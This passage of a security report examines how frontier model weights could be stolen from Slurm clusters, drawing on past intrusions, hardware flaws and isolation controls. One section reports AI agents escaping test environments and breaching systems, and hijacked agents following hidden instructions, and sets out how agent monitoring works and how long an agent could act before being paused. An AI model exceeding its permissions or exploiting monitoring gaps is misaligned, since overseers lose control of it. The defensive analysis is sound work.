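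Permissions also stop protecting a checkpoint once someone copies it. Most computers use discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file decides who else may use it. A member who copies a checkpoint owns the copy and can share it with any of the 160 employees outside the group. Prout and colleagues have modified Linux to limit such sharing between users, but their changes still allow an approved member to read the group's files.

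Another proposal is to give the checkpoints to a service account that no person can use, and have that account run the training jobs. This could work, but it abandons the standard arrangement, in which a job runs as the person who submitted it. It would also fail if researchers could still choose what code the account ran, because one of them could have it copy the checkpoints elsewhere.

### One company instead of many tenants

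The example cluster has an advantage over one shared by several organisations, whose rules and goals differ, as Prout and colleagues point out. A single company can vet all its users, put them under the same contract and dismiss those who break the rules. Its users have less reason to attack one another, so some of the defences a university needs against hostile tenants may matter less.

But the files here are worth far more. A typical theft on a shared research cluster might expose one group's unpublished results, while the 2 TB on this cluster would give the thief a frontier model. Even if the cooperative-user model holds for 39 of the 40 members, the last one could still steal the weights. A shared employer also does little to protect against outsiders, who can take over a loyal employee's account.

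Separating users still matters on such a cluster. The 160 employees outside the project group have no permission to read the checkpoints, but any of them can start a job on a compute node. If one of them, or someone using one of their accounts, becomes root on that node, the group permissions no longer protect the checkpoints.

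## Checking the trust assumption against past intrusions and AI agents

Outsiders have often used stolen accounts to get into research clusters. Two waves of intrusions, one between 2003 and 2005 and one in May 2020, spread from cluster to cluster because many researchers have accounts on several. Staff at some of the affected sites later described how the intruders got in, what they reached and how long it took to remove them.

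### The Stakkato intrusions

An intruder known as Stakkato broke into universities, supercomputing centres, companies and military systems from 2003 to 2005. *Our Current Threat Environment* (Nixon, 2013) puts the total at more than 1,000 sites in 18 months. *NSC News* (2006), the newsletter of Nixon's employer, the National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping, reported hundreds of sites, including CERN, MIT and most Swedish universities. A court later convicted a 16-year-old of six cases of data intrusion and gave him a suspended sentence because of his age.

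*Multiple UNIX compromises on campus*, a 2004 bulletin from Stanford's computing service (ITSS), describes the method. The attacker entered through an ordinary account, usually with a password he had captured or cracked elsewhere. If the machine was behind on its updates, he used a publicly known bug to become root. He could then replace the SSH program with a version that recorded the name and password of everyone who used it. Some of those people had accounts at other centres, which he could break into next.

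One of those centres was the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Singer's *tempting fate* (2005) recounts the attack there and includes a numbered list of the staff's mistakes. In the spring of 2004 the intruder logged in as a researcher whose password he had captured at a collaborating site. He immediately tried the same login on the centre's other machines and got into every one where the researcher had an account. On one workstation he became root, probably through a kernel bug. The staff had installed the patch for it but had not restarted the machine, so the patch had not taken effect.

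As root, he could switch to any other user on that workstation. He chose one who had an account on the machine that managed all the others, and logged in there. He then tried to run a command with administrator rights, but failed because the centre required separate credentials for such commands. The machine automatically emailed the staff about the failure, and the email exposed the intrusion.

The staff rebuilt the workstation, but over the following weeks the intruder became root on more machines, bringing the total to eight out of several hundred. He shut down the login node of one supercomputer, and the centre changed the passwords of several thousand users. He still logged in to ordinary accounts afterwards. Singer considered this tolerable as long as the intruder could not become root or reach the central servers.

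A developer with private weights could not tolerate this, because an ordinary account in the project group can read the checkpoint. Files in San Diego were also exposed. One file server accepted requests from any user's program without verifying the user ID in the request, so the intruder could read and change the files of anyone except root, without needing root access. Cluster storage that relies on the node to identify the user has a similar weakness.

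The staff learned of this only because someone at another university found a copy of Singer's email inbox and called him. Singer found no suspicious logins to his account and no sign that anyone had become root, and the team needed a few more weeks to work out what had happened. The intruder deleted several users' files before the team could fix the server. The centre disconnected itself from the internet, and the team then fixed the server by changing one setting.

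The National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping had two intrusions in June 2004 and was out of service for several weeks. Nixon (2004) told users in *Yet another intrusion* that the intruder had returned through an account whose brand-new password he had already stolen. Changing a password does not help if the user then types it on a machine that records it. The centre disconnected from all other networks while its staff examined every machine, which also left them unable to tell users what was happening.

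Sites without an alarm like San Diego's often relied on luck or an attentive user to detect an intrusion. At Stanford, some users noticed that the "last login" time did not match when they had last logged in. Others complained about a machine that had slowed down because the attacker was using it to crack passwords. A thief who only copied a checkpoint would be harder to notice.

### The European intrusions of May 2020

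The method remained in use after Stakkato. In 2011 an intruder on the University of Oslo's Titan cluster replaced the SSH software on one login node on 23 June, on another the next day and on the master node on 15 July. The intruder could therefore move freely around the cluster for at least three weeks. Nixon and his colleagues traced the likely source to the account of a user from a European astrophysics facility, which itself had many compromised machines. In 2013 Nixon estimated that 90 per cent of security incidents among research centres came from stolen or weak SSH credentials. Intruders who became root almost always did so through known bugs that already had a patch, or with a stolen root password.

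In May 2020 intruders compromised research supercomputers in Europe. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, counts nearly a dozen supercomputers and data centres in Switzerland, Germany and the United Kingdom. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research computing centres, which warned that the attacker was "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials".

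Many researchers log in with SSH keys instead of passwords. The user keeps a private key on her machine and puts the matching public key on every cluster she uses. Anyone who copies the private key can log in to all of them, unless a passphrase protects it. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) notes that a cluster's administrators cannot find out whether their users have set one. SSH also stores a list of the machines a user has visited, so a thief who steals the key often learns where to use it.

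Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster, Balena, had 400 users. Late on Monday 11 May, a colleague forwarded an email about trouble at ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Bath's staff found that one of the affected accounts could also reach Balena. On Tuesday evening they had no sign that anyone had gained root access, but they blocked outgoing access as a precaution. By Wednesday afternoon they believed the intruder had compromised the cluster and took it offline.

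That night another British site sent them descriptions of two files its own intruder had used. One was a hidden program that gave him a root shell, and the other was probably a toolkit for altering logs. Bath brought Balena back on Friday 22 May, after nine days. The team still did not know how the intruder had become root, so they could not be sure their updates had fixed the problem. Davenport thinks it was a previously unknown bug, which would make it an exception to Nixon's pattern. He says that six years later, people outside classified circles still do not know what it was.

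Bath learned of the attack from other people rather than from its own monitoring. The warning had passed from the Jülich research centre in Germany to the German branch of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer, then to Cray's British branch, and then to Edinburgh. Bath later used 3 May, eight days before the first email, as the start of the attack when deciding which users had to change their passwords. To copy the example cluster's 2 TB of weights in eight days, a thief would need only about 23 megabits per second, slower than many home broadband connections.

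SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020) reports that Edinburgh disabled logins to ARCHER on 11 May but let running and queued jobs continue. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) report that the operators of Isambard, another British system, also took it offline and let its jobs run until the Wednesday morning. This is a reasonable way to save researchers' work, but it would be a mistake on a cluster with private weights, because the intruder's queued jobs would run too.

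Attendees at that HPC-UK meeting on 26 May discussed whether to require a second proof of identity at login. Someone asked whether this would be overkill and hold back research, since it interferes with automated workflows and large data transfers. Others considered it a reasonable way to stop an attack spreading between sites, and US centres already used it widely. San Diego had introduced such a check after 2004, but only for administrators, and Singer thought it too expensive for everyone else.

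### What the intruders took

Investigators disagreed about what the 2020 intruders wanted. EGI's security team said the attackers were after computing power to mine cryptocurrency, but it described two incidents that "may or may not be correlated", as SecurityWeek reported. In a statement quoted in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the University of Edinburgh called the mining reports incorrect. Davenport suspects the mining may have been camouflage.

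They also found little evidence of stolen data. Edinburgh had no evidence that the incident had affected research, client or personal data. Davenport reported at the time that Bath had no evidence "either way" on whether the intruder had taken anything. The government of Bavaria, where one of the affected centres is located, said in reply to Adjei's parliamentary question *IT-Sicherheit in systemkritischen Einrichtungen* (2020) that it knew of no theft of unpublished research data from the state's universities in the previous ten years.

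Bath's wording is the most careful of the three, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Singer learned that his inbox had been copied only because the copy turned up on someone else's machine. An intruder who can become root and alter logs can also remove the few traces that copying leaves, so "no evidence of theft" is weak evidence that no theft took place.

The earlier wave did include the theft of a valuable company secret, the source code of Cisco, whose equipment directs much of the internet's traffic. Prince (2009), in *Swedish Hacker Indicted for Attacking Cisco, NASA*, reports that US prosecutors charged a Swede known as Stakkato with that theft and with breaking into NASA's supercomputing division. Source code is a fair comparison for model weights because a thief needs only one copy and the owner still has the original.

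None of these intrusions involved the weights of a frontier model, so they can't be used to estimate how often anyone has tried to take weights through a batch scheduler, or how often it has worked. A developer that lost weights this way might not notice, or might not disclose it publicly. The intruders were also outsiders with stolen logins, so their success is good evidence about compromised accounts but not about how often a developer's own employees would turn against it.

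### What an ordinary account could do on Derecho

In *Cray EX Security Experiences*, Matthews (2024) tested what a hostile account holder could do on Derecho, a supercomputer of about 2,000 nodes at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). Derecho was built by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and runs PBS Pro, a batch scheduler that does the same job as Slurm. NCAR has a 281-page document describing its security controls. Matthews, an engineer at NCAR, manages systems and is not a security specialist. He did the work mainly to have something to present at a conference.

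He began with the program that starts a parallel job's processes on its nodes, because such a program can act as any user. After reading HPE's manual pages, he used it to run a command as another user. An ordinary account holder could therefore act as any user who ran a job. On a cluster that trains a model, those users would include the members of the project group, so any employee with an account could have read the checkpoints.

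He then found a possible route to root. Compute nodes load their operating system over the network from a management server, and on this type of machine they could still reach that server after booting. An ordinary user could therefore download the system image and search it for secrets such as the MUNGE key. NCAR adds its secrets after the nodes have booted, so they are not in the image. At a Slurm site that left the MUNGE key in the image, a user could forge credentials for any user without first becoming root on a node.

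From the compute nodes, users could also reach the small controllers that manage each node's hardware and log in with a password that Cray had used for years. They could then switch nodes off or reconfigure their firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Matthews expected this to cause disruption more than theft. He accepted part of the blame, because NCAR had assumed the network would keep users away from the controllers and had asked for an equally weak password.

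HPE responded quickly to the report about the launcher, but took much longer to give other customers the fix:

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 January | Matthews reports the flaw |
| 17 January | HPE replies that the behaviour is not intended |
| 18 January | HPE supplies a test version, which also refuses to run normal jobs |
| 26 January | HPE supplies a version that appears to work, and NCAR installs it |
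| April | HPE publishes a notice about the flaw, but no patch |
| End of April | The patch is still not public |

NCAR had a working fix in ten days, while other sites were still waiting after more than three months. For part of that time, those sites were worse off than before because HPE had announced the flaw without publishing the patch. The report about the management server had been open for months when Matthews gave his talk in May, and he saw little progress on it. In 2016, he had also reported a very similar flaw in related software from another manufacturer, SGI, which gave him a configuration that turned off the affected function but did not repair it.

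The flaws were in HPE's launcher and in the way the machine starts up, not in PBS Pro. A Slurm cluster might avoid the launcher problem, since Slurm's own daemons normally start a job's processes. It would not avoid the startup flaws, because they do not depend on the scheduler. A developer that carefully secured Slurm could still lose its weights through software the hardware manufacturer installed.

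Matthews tested one manufacturer's machine at one centre, and a frontier developer probably has more security staff than NCAR. But his method was simple. He looked for software that could act as any user and told it to do so, which he suspects nobody at the manufacturer had tried. NCAR had documented its controls at length, yet the flaw remained until someone with an ordinary account tested the machine.

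### AI agents as account holders

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files and use other services, often for hours without supervision. A researcher might ask one to find out why a training run keeps crashing. If the agent runs under her account, it has all her permissions, so it can copy the latest checkpoint as well as inspect it.

The trust assumption can fail even when the researcher is loyal. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent", which follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data or tools while it keeps all its user's rights.

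An agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker's help. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems during testing and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have reported similar escapes from test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. Tests of hacking ability probably encourage such behaviour more than routine research does, so we cannot infer from these cases how often an agent debugging a training run would misbehave.

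The cooperative-user model was a judgement about people. A researcher who attacks her own cluster risks her job, her reputation and possibly a criminal conviction, and her colleagues may notice something is wrong. None of these deterrents clearly applies to an agent. One researcher can also run dozens of agents at once, and all their work will be listed under her account in the job records. Giving each agent its own account would make the records clearer but would not protect the weights if those accounts could read the checkpoint.

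### OpenAI's changes to its research clusters

OpenAI stopped relying on its agents to stay within bounds. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Some resumed under the new controls and others needed further changes.

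OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. The company was also cautious because it had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety policy. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made the work more urgent.

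The new rules treat code written by a model as untrusted. That code, and any software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output, must run in a more strongly isolated environment. OpenAI redesigned its networks so that breaking into one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent privileges. It requires the strictest version of these controls for Astra and all cyber-related work. Many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August because OpenAI had not finished moving them to the new environments.

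These measures come close to node containment and part of the outbound limit. A standard Slurm cluster, with its shared key and storage, does the opposite. However, OpenAI has described running its research on Kubernetes, a different kind of system for managing jobs, so its experience is not a test of Slurm. OpenAI also does not say who can read its checkpoints, and isolating an agent's code does not stop a researcher from copying a file herself. The description of these measures is OpenAI's own, and the company says it has only started to put some of the requirements in place.

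OpenAI says that before the changes it focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Now small detectors check the model's internal activity as it generates each token, or unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions for unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat the safeguards. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as one it calls Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

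OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, after which they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after its behaviour was first detected. On the example cluster, sending out all 2 TB of weights in that hour would require a connection of about 4.4 gigabits per second, or 1.1 if the agent first compressed them to 500 GB. A data centre's outside connection can easily be faster than that, so monitoring on this schedule would protect the weights only if something else limited how much data could leave.

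## Separating users from one another on a batch cluster

A Slurm site can isolate its users from one another far better than the defaults do. Prout and colleagues describe the controls at MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre in enough detail for another site to copy them. The controls are meant to prevent users from observing one another's work or sharing data, except through a project group that the centre has approved.

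In the talk *HPC Security*, team members Reuther and Prout (2024) explained why they had stopped relying on the login. They argued that a cluster's "thick outer shell" is no longer enough. They cited Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and Reality Winner, three contractors who took secret material from US intelligence work, and concluded that vetting people can't be the only protection. They also found commercial security software a poor fit. Its makers accept any slowdown that a person wouldn't notice, and they treat each machine as a separate system, whereas a parallel job runs across many.

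Most of Lincoln's controls are therefore ordinary Linux and Slurm settings. The centre wrote the rest and has published the code for its file permissions and firewall.

### Processes and jobs

Linux lists every running process in a directory called /proc, along with the command that started it. Commands often contain file paths and sometimes secrets, and by default anyone logged in to the machine can read them. Lincoln uses the hidepid option, which shows users only their own processes. Support staff who need to find out whose job is overloading a node can run a tool that lifts the restriction for their session. HPC Wiki recommends testing hidepid carefully before turning it on, because it can interfere with monitoring services.

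The hidepid option helped make up for a flaw in Slurm that its developers fixed in November 2020. The flaw was in the way Slurm displayed a job's graphical windows on the user's own screen. To set up the display, Slurm passed a secret called a "magic cookie" to a helper program as part of a command. Kaplan (2020), in *CVE-2020-27746*, explained that an attacker who watched /proc at the right moment could steal the cookie and might then connect to the victim's graphical session. Only jobs that had requested this kind of display were at risk. NIST's *CVE-2020-27746 Detail* (2020) lists Slurm versions before 19.05.8, and 20.x versions before 20.02.6, as vulnerable. At Lincoln, hidepid had reduced the risk before the flaw was announced, because it kept other users from seeing the command.

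Slurm's job records can reveal similar details, and Lincoln hides those too. However, the setting that does this hides the whole queue, and researchers who plan their work around the queue would miss that information. Burian (2021), in *Limit job detail in scontrol without limiting squeue*, asked other Slurm users for a way to hide the file paths in job details while still letting people see that others had jobs waiting.

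### Nodes and GPUs

Schedulers can run several users' jobs on one node, but Lincoln gives each node to one user at a time. If a job leaves some of the node's processors free, only the same user's other jobs can use them. Giving every job its own node would be stricter, but it would waste a lot of capacity when someone runs thousands of small jobs. Lincoln's rule also improves reliability, because a job that uses up a node's memory can crash only its owner's other jobs. Large training runs usually fill whole nodes, so a frontier developer would lose little by adopting the rule.

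Slurm's pam_slurm_adopt module lets a user log in to a compute node over SSH only while she has a job running there. This limits which compute nodes an intruder can reach with a stolen account. The module also attaches the SSH session to the user's job so that Slurm can clean up the session's processes when the job ends.

GPUs need separate treatment because they don't record who owns the data in their memory. They also don't clear that memory between jobs, so the next user could read what the last job left behind. On a training cluster, that data could include part of the model. Lincoln sets the permissions on each GPU's device file so that only the user assigned that GPU can open the file. When a job ends, a clean-up script runs the manufacturer's procedure for clearing the GPU.

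### Files and project groups

Sites often use a setting called umask to make new files private, but a file's owner can undo this with one command. MIT Lincoln Laboratory modified the Linux kernel to add a "security mask" that users can't override, so files stay closed to everyone outside their group. The modified kernel also stops owners from giving access to groups they don't belong to. Root owns the top level of each home directory, so users can't open that to others either.

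Other centres are less strict. Unity, an academic cluster based at the University of Massachusetts, uses normal Linux permissions and regularly checks for files that people outside the research group can read. A checkpoint could therefore stay exposed until the next check. *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)*, from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, describes an intermediate policy in which new files start out private but users may change their permissions.

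At Lincoln, people share files through project groups. Data stewards approve each group's members and are responsible for what the group stores and does. MIT SuperCloud is a cluster built on Lincoln's system. According to its user guide, *Shared Groups*, a user asks to join a group by emailing the staff and copying the group's owner, and the staff add the user once the owner agrees. Anyone who proposes a new group must state whether it will hold non-public data. Any user can list the names of all the groups, so a developer should avoid naming a group after an unannounced model.

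Support staff can lift the security mask for a session to publish software, datasets or AI models to every user. This is convenient for open models, but with private weights, one mistake could expose a checkpoint to everyone with an account. A developer with private weights should therefore require a second person's approval.

### How the firewall decides

On most clusters, any process can connect to any other over the internal network, so the receiving program has to check who is connecting, and research software often doesn't. A conventional firewall wouldn't help much, because it filters connections by machine and port number, and a scheduler may start any user's new program on any node. *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) describes a prototype that filters by user instead.

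Suppose a researcher with user ID 5012 has a training job on nodes A and B, and her process on node A tries to connect to her process on node B.

1. The first packet arrives at node B. The kernel holds it in a queue and passes it to the firewall's daemon.
2. The daemon requests the identity of both processes. A helper daemon on node B looks up the one that is listening, and its counterpart on node A looks up the one that is calling. The helpers communicate through a port that ordinary users can't open, which makes it hard to forge an answer.
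3. Each helper finds the network socket in its own kernel, searches for the process that has the socket open, and returns that process's user ID and groups.
4. The firewall's daemon compares the answers. Both processes belong to user 5012, so it accepts the connection. If the users were different, it would accept only if the caller belonged to the listening process's primary group.
5. The kernel remembers the accepted connection and lets later packets through without another check. If the daemon had refused, it would have dropped the packet and told node A to stop trying. If an answer had failed to arrive in time, it would have dropped the packet without a message, so that node A could try again.

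By default, a user's primary group contains only that user, so other users can't connect to her programs. To share a service with her team, she starts it with the project group as its primary group. The 2016 rules made exceptions for system services and for ports below 1024, which ordinary users can't open.

The firewall adds almost no delay to large transfers because it checks only the first packet of each connection. In tests on a 10-gigabit network, Prout and colleagues found no perceptible difference for bulk data. Programs that open many short connections slow down more. A test program in which each thread opened 1,000 connections and sent one byte over each took about 90 per cent longer with up to seven threads, and the delay grew with more threads. Training jobs mostly open their connections at the start and keep them, so their delay should be small.

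### The remaining gaps

Prout and colleagues list several ways in which users can still exchange or leak data:

- **Shared temporary directories.** All users of a machine can write to directories such as /tmp. The security mask protects the contents of the files there but not their names.
- **Abstract sockets.** Two programs on the same machine can communicate through a socket that has a name but no file, so file permissions don't apply to it.
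- **Direct InfiniBand traffic.** InfiniBand is a fast network that lets one node read or write another's memory. Most programs first set up the exchange over an ordinary connection, which the firewall checks. A program that uses InfiniBand's own connection manager avoids the check.

Giving whole nodes to one user makes the first two gaps less serious, since they matter mainly on login nodes and other machines that several people use at once. SchedMD's *Namespace Plugins* explains that Slurm can also give each job a private /tmp. The newer of the two plugins for this arrived in version 25.11 and can also hide other jobs' processes. *We are pleased to announce the availability of Slurm version 25.11.5* (Garey, 2026) lists fixes for several bugs that had made the newer plugin unstable. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) presents it as the basis for Slurm's future work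 on isolating jobs. The private directories belong to jobs, though, so they don't help people who share a login node.

The InfiniBand gap matters more on a training cluster, where nodes constantly exchange data over such networks. *SETOSS*, by Whitehurst, D'Hooge and Foraker, describes Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's attempt to address it, a two-year project funded for one full-time position. The laboratory combines Lincoln's firewall with SELinux, a set of Linux access rules that users can't change. Administrators assign each project a category and divide the InfiniBand network by category.

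Prout and colleagues doubt that such categories can scale to thousands of users and groups. A frontier developer has less reason to worry, because it could start with two categories, one for the protected model and one for everything else. But a category covers a whole project, so it doesn't separate the people within it.

All of these controls also assume that only trusted administrators are root, because root on a node can switch them off.

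It is harder to judge how well the whole system would withstand a determined attacker, because Prout and colleagues describe a working system but report no trial of a deliberate attack on it. They make the modest claim that it greatly reduces "accidental data leakage". They are more confident about their file permissions and firewall, which they say effectively prevent users from sharing data through files or ordinary connections unless they have a group in common. Matthews found at NCAR that good documentation is no substitute for a trial. The separation also depends on Slurm's code, and a bug like the one in its file-sending tool can undermine that separation. A developer that copied Lincoln's design would still need to test its own version by attacking it.

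### The controls on the example cluster

Suppose the developer in the earlier example adopts all of Lincoln's controls. Suppose also that a stranger has taken over the account of one of the 160 employees outside the project group, and that one of the group's 40 members has decided to steal the weights. The table covers the case where the controls work as intended and neither attacker gains root access.

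| Can the attacker... | Stranger outside the group | Member of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Find the checkpoints through the job list? | No | She already knows where they are |
| Log in to a node that is running a colleague's training job? | No | No |
| Connect to a colleague's training process? | No, except perhaps directly over InfiniBand | Only if the colleague has opened it to the group, or perhaps over InfiniBand |
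| Read weights left in a GPU's memory? | No | No |
| Open a checkpoint? | No | Yes |
| Send a copy out through a login node? | He has no copy to send | Yes |

The controls contain an intruder well. Under the earlier illustrative assumption of a 0.5 per cent risk per person per year, the chance that at least one of the 160 people steals something or loses control of an account is about 55 per cent a year. Any such account could be used to explore the cluster if the controls weren't there to limit the intruder to what a bug or a careless colleague exposes. The security mask also prevents one of the most likely kinds of carelessness, leaving a checkpoint readable by everyone.

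The member can still open the file. In a 2024 talk, Prout and colleagues said Lincoln's controls limit the damage from misbehaving code to "just that user's account". On a research cluster, that damage might affect one person's simulations, but here it would include the whole model.

User separation could do more about AI agents if the developer gave each agent its own account outside the project group. The controls would then keep the agent from reading the checkpoints, as they do for any other user outside the group. The agent could still write code and test it on small models. But it couldn't investigate a crash that occurs only when the full model loads, and a researcher who wanted help with that would be tempted to run the agent under her own account.

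### Smaller groups

Forty people may be too many, since some of them may prepare data or maintain tools and never need a checkpoint. Nebius' *Managing file access in a Soperator cluster*, a guide to a commercial Slurm service for machine learning, suggests separate groups for people with different roles, each with its own access to training data and results. Removing people who don't use the checkpoints takes almost no effort, and a developer should do it first.

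Further cuts affect the people who keep the run going. A run on 1,000 nodes can crash at any hour, and on this cluster only someone who can read the checkpoint can restart it. Covering a full week takes 21 eight-hour shifts. The table uses the same illustrative risk as before and assumes that the group splits the shifts equally.

| People in the group | Chance of a theft or lost account in a year | Shifts per person per week |
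|---|---|---|
| 40 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 5% | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4 |

Twenty people can manage the work, but five would spend most of their working time watching the run and would also have to test checkpoints for everyone else. After a crash, all 1,000 nodes would sit idle until one of the five was available.

Adding someone in an emergency also takes time. According to Brigham Young University's *Group File Sharing*, a new group's permissions can take 15 minutes to reach every system, and users then have to log out and back in. The university also lets group owners restrict membership to people who have enrolled in two-factor authentication, an easy precaution that a training team could copy.

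Groups also cause everyday problems. *User Groups & Shared Directories on Biowulf/Helix*, from NIH HPC at the US National Institutes of Health, describes a common one, in which a member sets the wrong permissions on a file and locks out her colleagues. Staff won't correct the permissions while the file's owner is still in the group, so the others have to find her. If the file were the latest checkpoint and its owner were asleep, the training run would have to wait. Prout and colleagues acknowledge that some of Lincoln's users may find approved groups bureaucratic, but they regard the procedure as a chance to teach people how to handle data properly.

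Files can also leak from a small group to a larger one. Linux lets a file's owner assign it to any group she belongs to. If a member of the five-person checkpoint group also belongs to the 40-person project group, she can copy a checkpoint and assign the copy to the larger group. Lincoln's security mask allows this because she belongs to both. She might do it to let a colleague run a test, and the small group's steward would have no say.

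Dividing the checkpoint doesn't help. If the developer split the files among four groups of ten people, each group could read only a quarter of the model. But a restart has to load all four quarters, and the job has only the permissions of the person who submitted it. That person would need to belong to all four groups and could then copy the whole model. As long as jobs run with their submitter's permissions, even a group with only one member would fail the copy limit.

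## Securing logins, administrators and the scheduler's keys

Even if the project group is small, an outsider can steal a member's login, and a Slurm administrator can submit a job in a member's name. A developer can make both much harder. Logins are the place to start, because Nixon estimates that most security incidents at research centres came from stolen or weak SSH credentials.

### Logins that expire

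A thief can copy a password or an SSH key file without the owner noticing. A hardware security key is a small device that is much harder to copy because its private key never leaves it. To log in, the owner touches the device, which then signs a challenge from the login service.

Slurm sites have to add this protection themselves. Canonical's *Security hardening guidelines*, written for a packaged version of Slurm, suggests SSH keys, strong ciphers, a tool that blocks repeated guesses and limits on IP addresses. The list, which Canonical calls non-exhaustive, doesn't include a second factor. A site that took only these measures would still be vulnerable to the kind of key theft that spread the 2020 intrusions.

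Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 GPUs, has a stricter design. Its operators, Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design*, describe it as it stood when only the first phase of the machine was running. A researcher logs in as follows:

1. She runs a small program on her laptop, which takes her public SSH key and opens a login page.
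2. She proves her identity there, usually through her university. The service then checks that she still belongs to an active project.
3. A certificate authority signs her public key. The resulting certificate lists her account names and expires after a short time.
4. She connects to a jump host, a stripped-down machine that only forwards SSH connections, and it passes her on to a login node. The login nodes themselves are not directly accessible from the internet.

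A thief who copies her private key and certificate can log in only until the certificate expires. That is a large improvement on an ordinary SSH key, which may work for years, but it may not be enough to protect the weights. If certificates lasted eight hours, a thief could send out the example cluster's 2 TB in that time at about 560 megabits per second, which a data centre's connection can easily handle.

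Certificate expiry also doesn't close an open connection, because SSH checks the certificate only at login. Isambard-AI therefore has a kill switch that people outside its team control. They can cut off one user or, in an extreme case, shut down the jump hosts for everyone. On the example cluster, whoever cuts off a user would also have to cancel that user's jobs, which keep running without a connection.

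Alam and colleagues specify hardware keys for administrators, while most researchers log in through their universities' services. A frontier developer runs its own identity service, so it can require hardware keys from everyone.

Isambard-AI's practice of giving each researcher a separate Linux account for each project is also worth copying. At the example developer, a member could then use one account for the training run and another for everyday work, and an AI agent running under the everyday account couldn't open a checkpoint. This would also close the gap between the small checkpoint group and the larger project group, because no single account would belong to both. A member could still copy files between her accounts through her laptop.

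The usual objection to second factors is that automated workflows have no one present to touch the key. The developer can instead give each workflow its own SSH certificate, restricted to one command and one source address. A general-purpose certificate for automation would be an easier target for thieves than the researchers' own logins.

### A separate route to the control plane

NIST's overlay for high-performance computing covers access to the management zone. The details here come from the public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), so a developer should check the wording of the final version before adopting any of them.

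Under control AC-17(4), administrators should enter the management zone through an approved gateway, and their route should not overlap with the users'. Isambard-AI has a separate management network, which administrators reach through a private encrypted network and their own jump host. An intruder who takes over a login node then finds no administrator connections there to hijack.

Compute nodes still need some contact with the management zone, at least to start up and receive jobs. After his findings on Derecho, Matthews recommended delivering secrets only after a node has booted, and then blocking ordinary users on the node from the management network. Anyone with root access on the node could remove that block, so the developer should also enforce it in the network switches.

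Slurm itself can give an attacker a way to become root. Debian's *CVE-2026-65108* describes a memory error that an attacker can trigger in slurmstepd, the process that manages a job's steps on a node, while it runs as root. Debian lists a fix for its current stable release but shows the previous one as still vulnerable. A separate management network doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because slurmstepd has to run on the same nodes as the jobs.

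### Why one key can forge every identity

MUNGE's shared key is dangerous because the same key both creates and checks credentials. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check that the results match. Any machine that can check a credential can therefore forge one. With public-key signatures, the receiver needs only the public key, which can't create signatures.

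The job step credentials in Slurm's 2003 design had such signatures. Under SchedMD's current instructions, MUNGE or Slurm's own plugin handles these credentials too, so they now depend on the shared key.

The draft overlay also requires a second factor from anyone who changes identity inside the cluster. Someone with the shared key never encounters that check, because they can forge a credential for user 5012 that Slurm can't distinguish from a real one.

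The MUNGE flaw of February 2026 let a local user corrupt the daemon's memory by sending it a message with an oversized length field, which made it possible to extract key material (Dunlap, 2026, *CVE-2026-25506*). A researcher found the flaw during a security audit, and Dunlap, who maintains MUNGE, had no indication that anyone had exploited it.

Dunlap advised sites to schedule maintenance and replace their keys after installing the fix, but Wickberg thought this unnecessary for sites that installed it promptly. A developer with private weights should follow Dunlap's advice, because the flaw affected every version from 0.5 to 0.5.17 and a prompt update doesn't protect against an attacker who had found it earlier. Replacing the key would interrupt training, but the run could resume from its last checkpoint.

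### What newer versions of Slurm change

| Option | Available since | What improves | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm's own authentication | 23.11 | The cluster no longer depends on MUNGE's code | Every node has a shared key |
| A file with several keys | 24.05 | Administrators can replace a key without restarting the whole cluster at once | Every node has the file |
| Encrypted connections (TLS) | 25.05 | Each central service has its own private key | User identities depend on the shared key |
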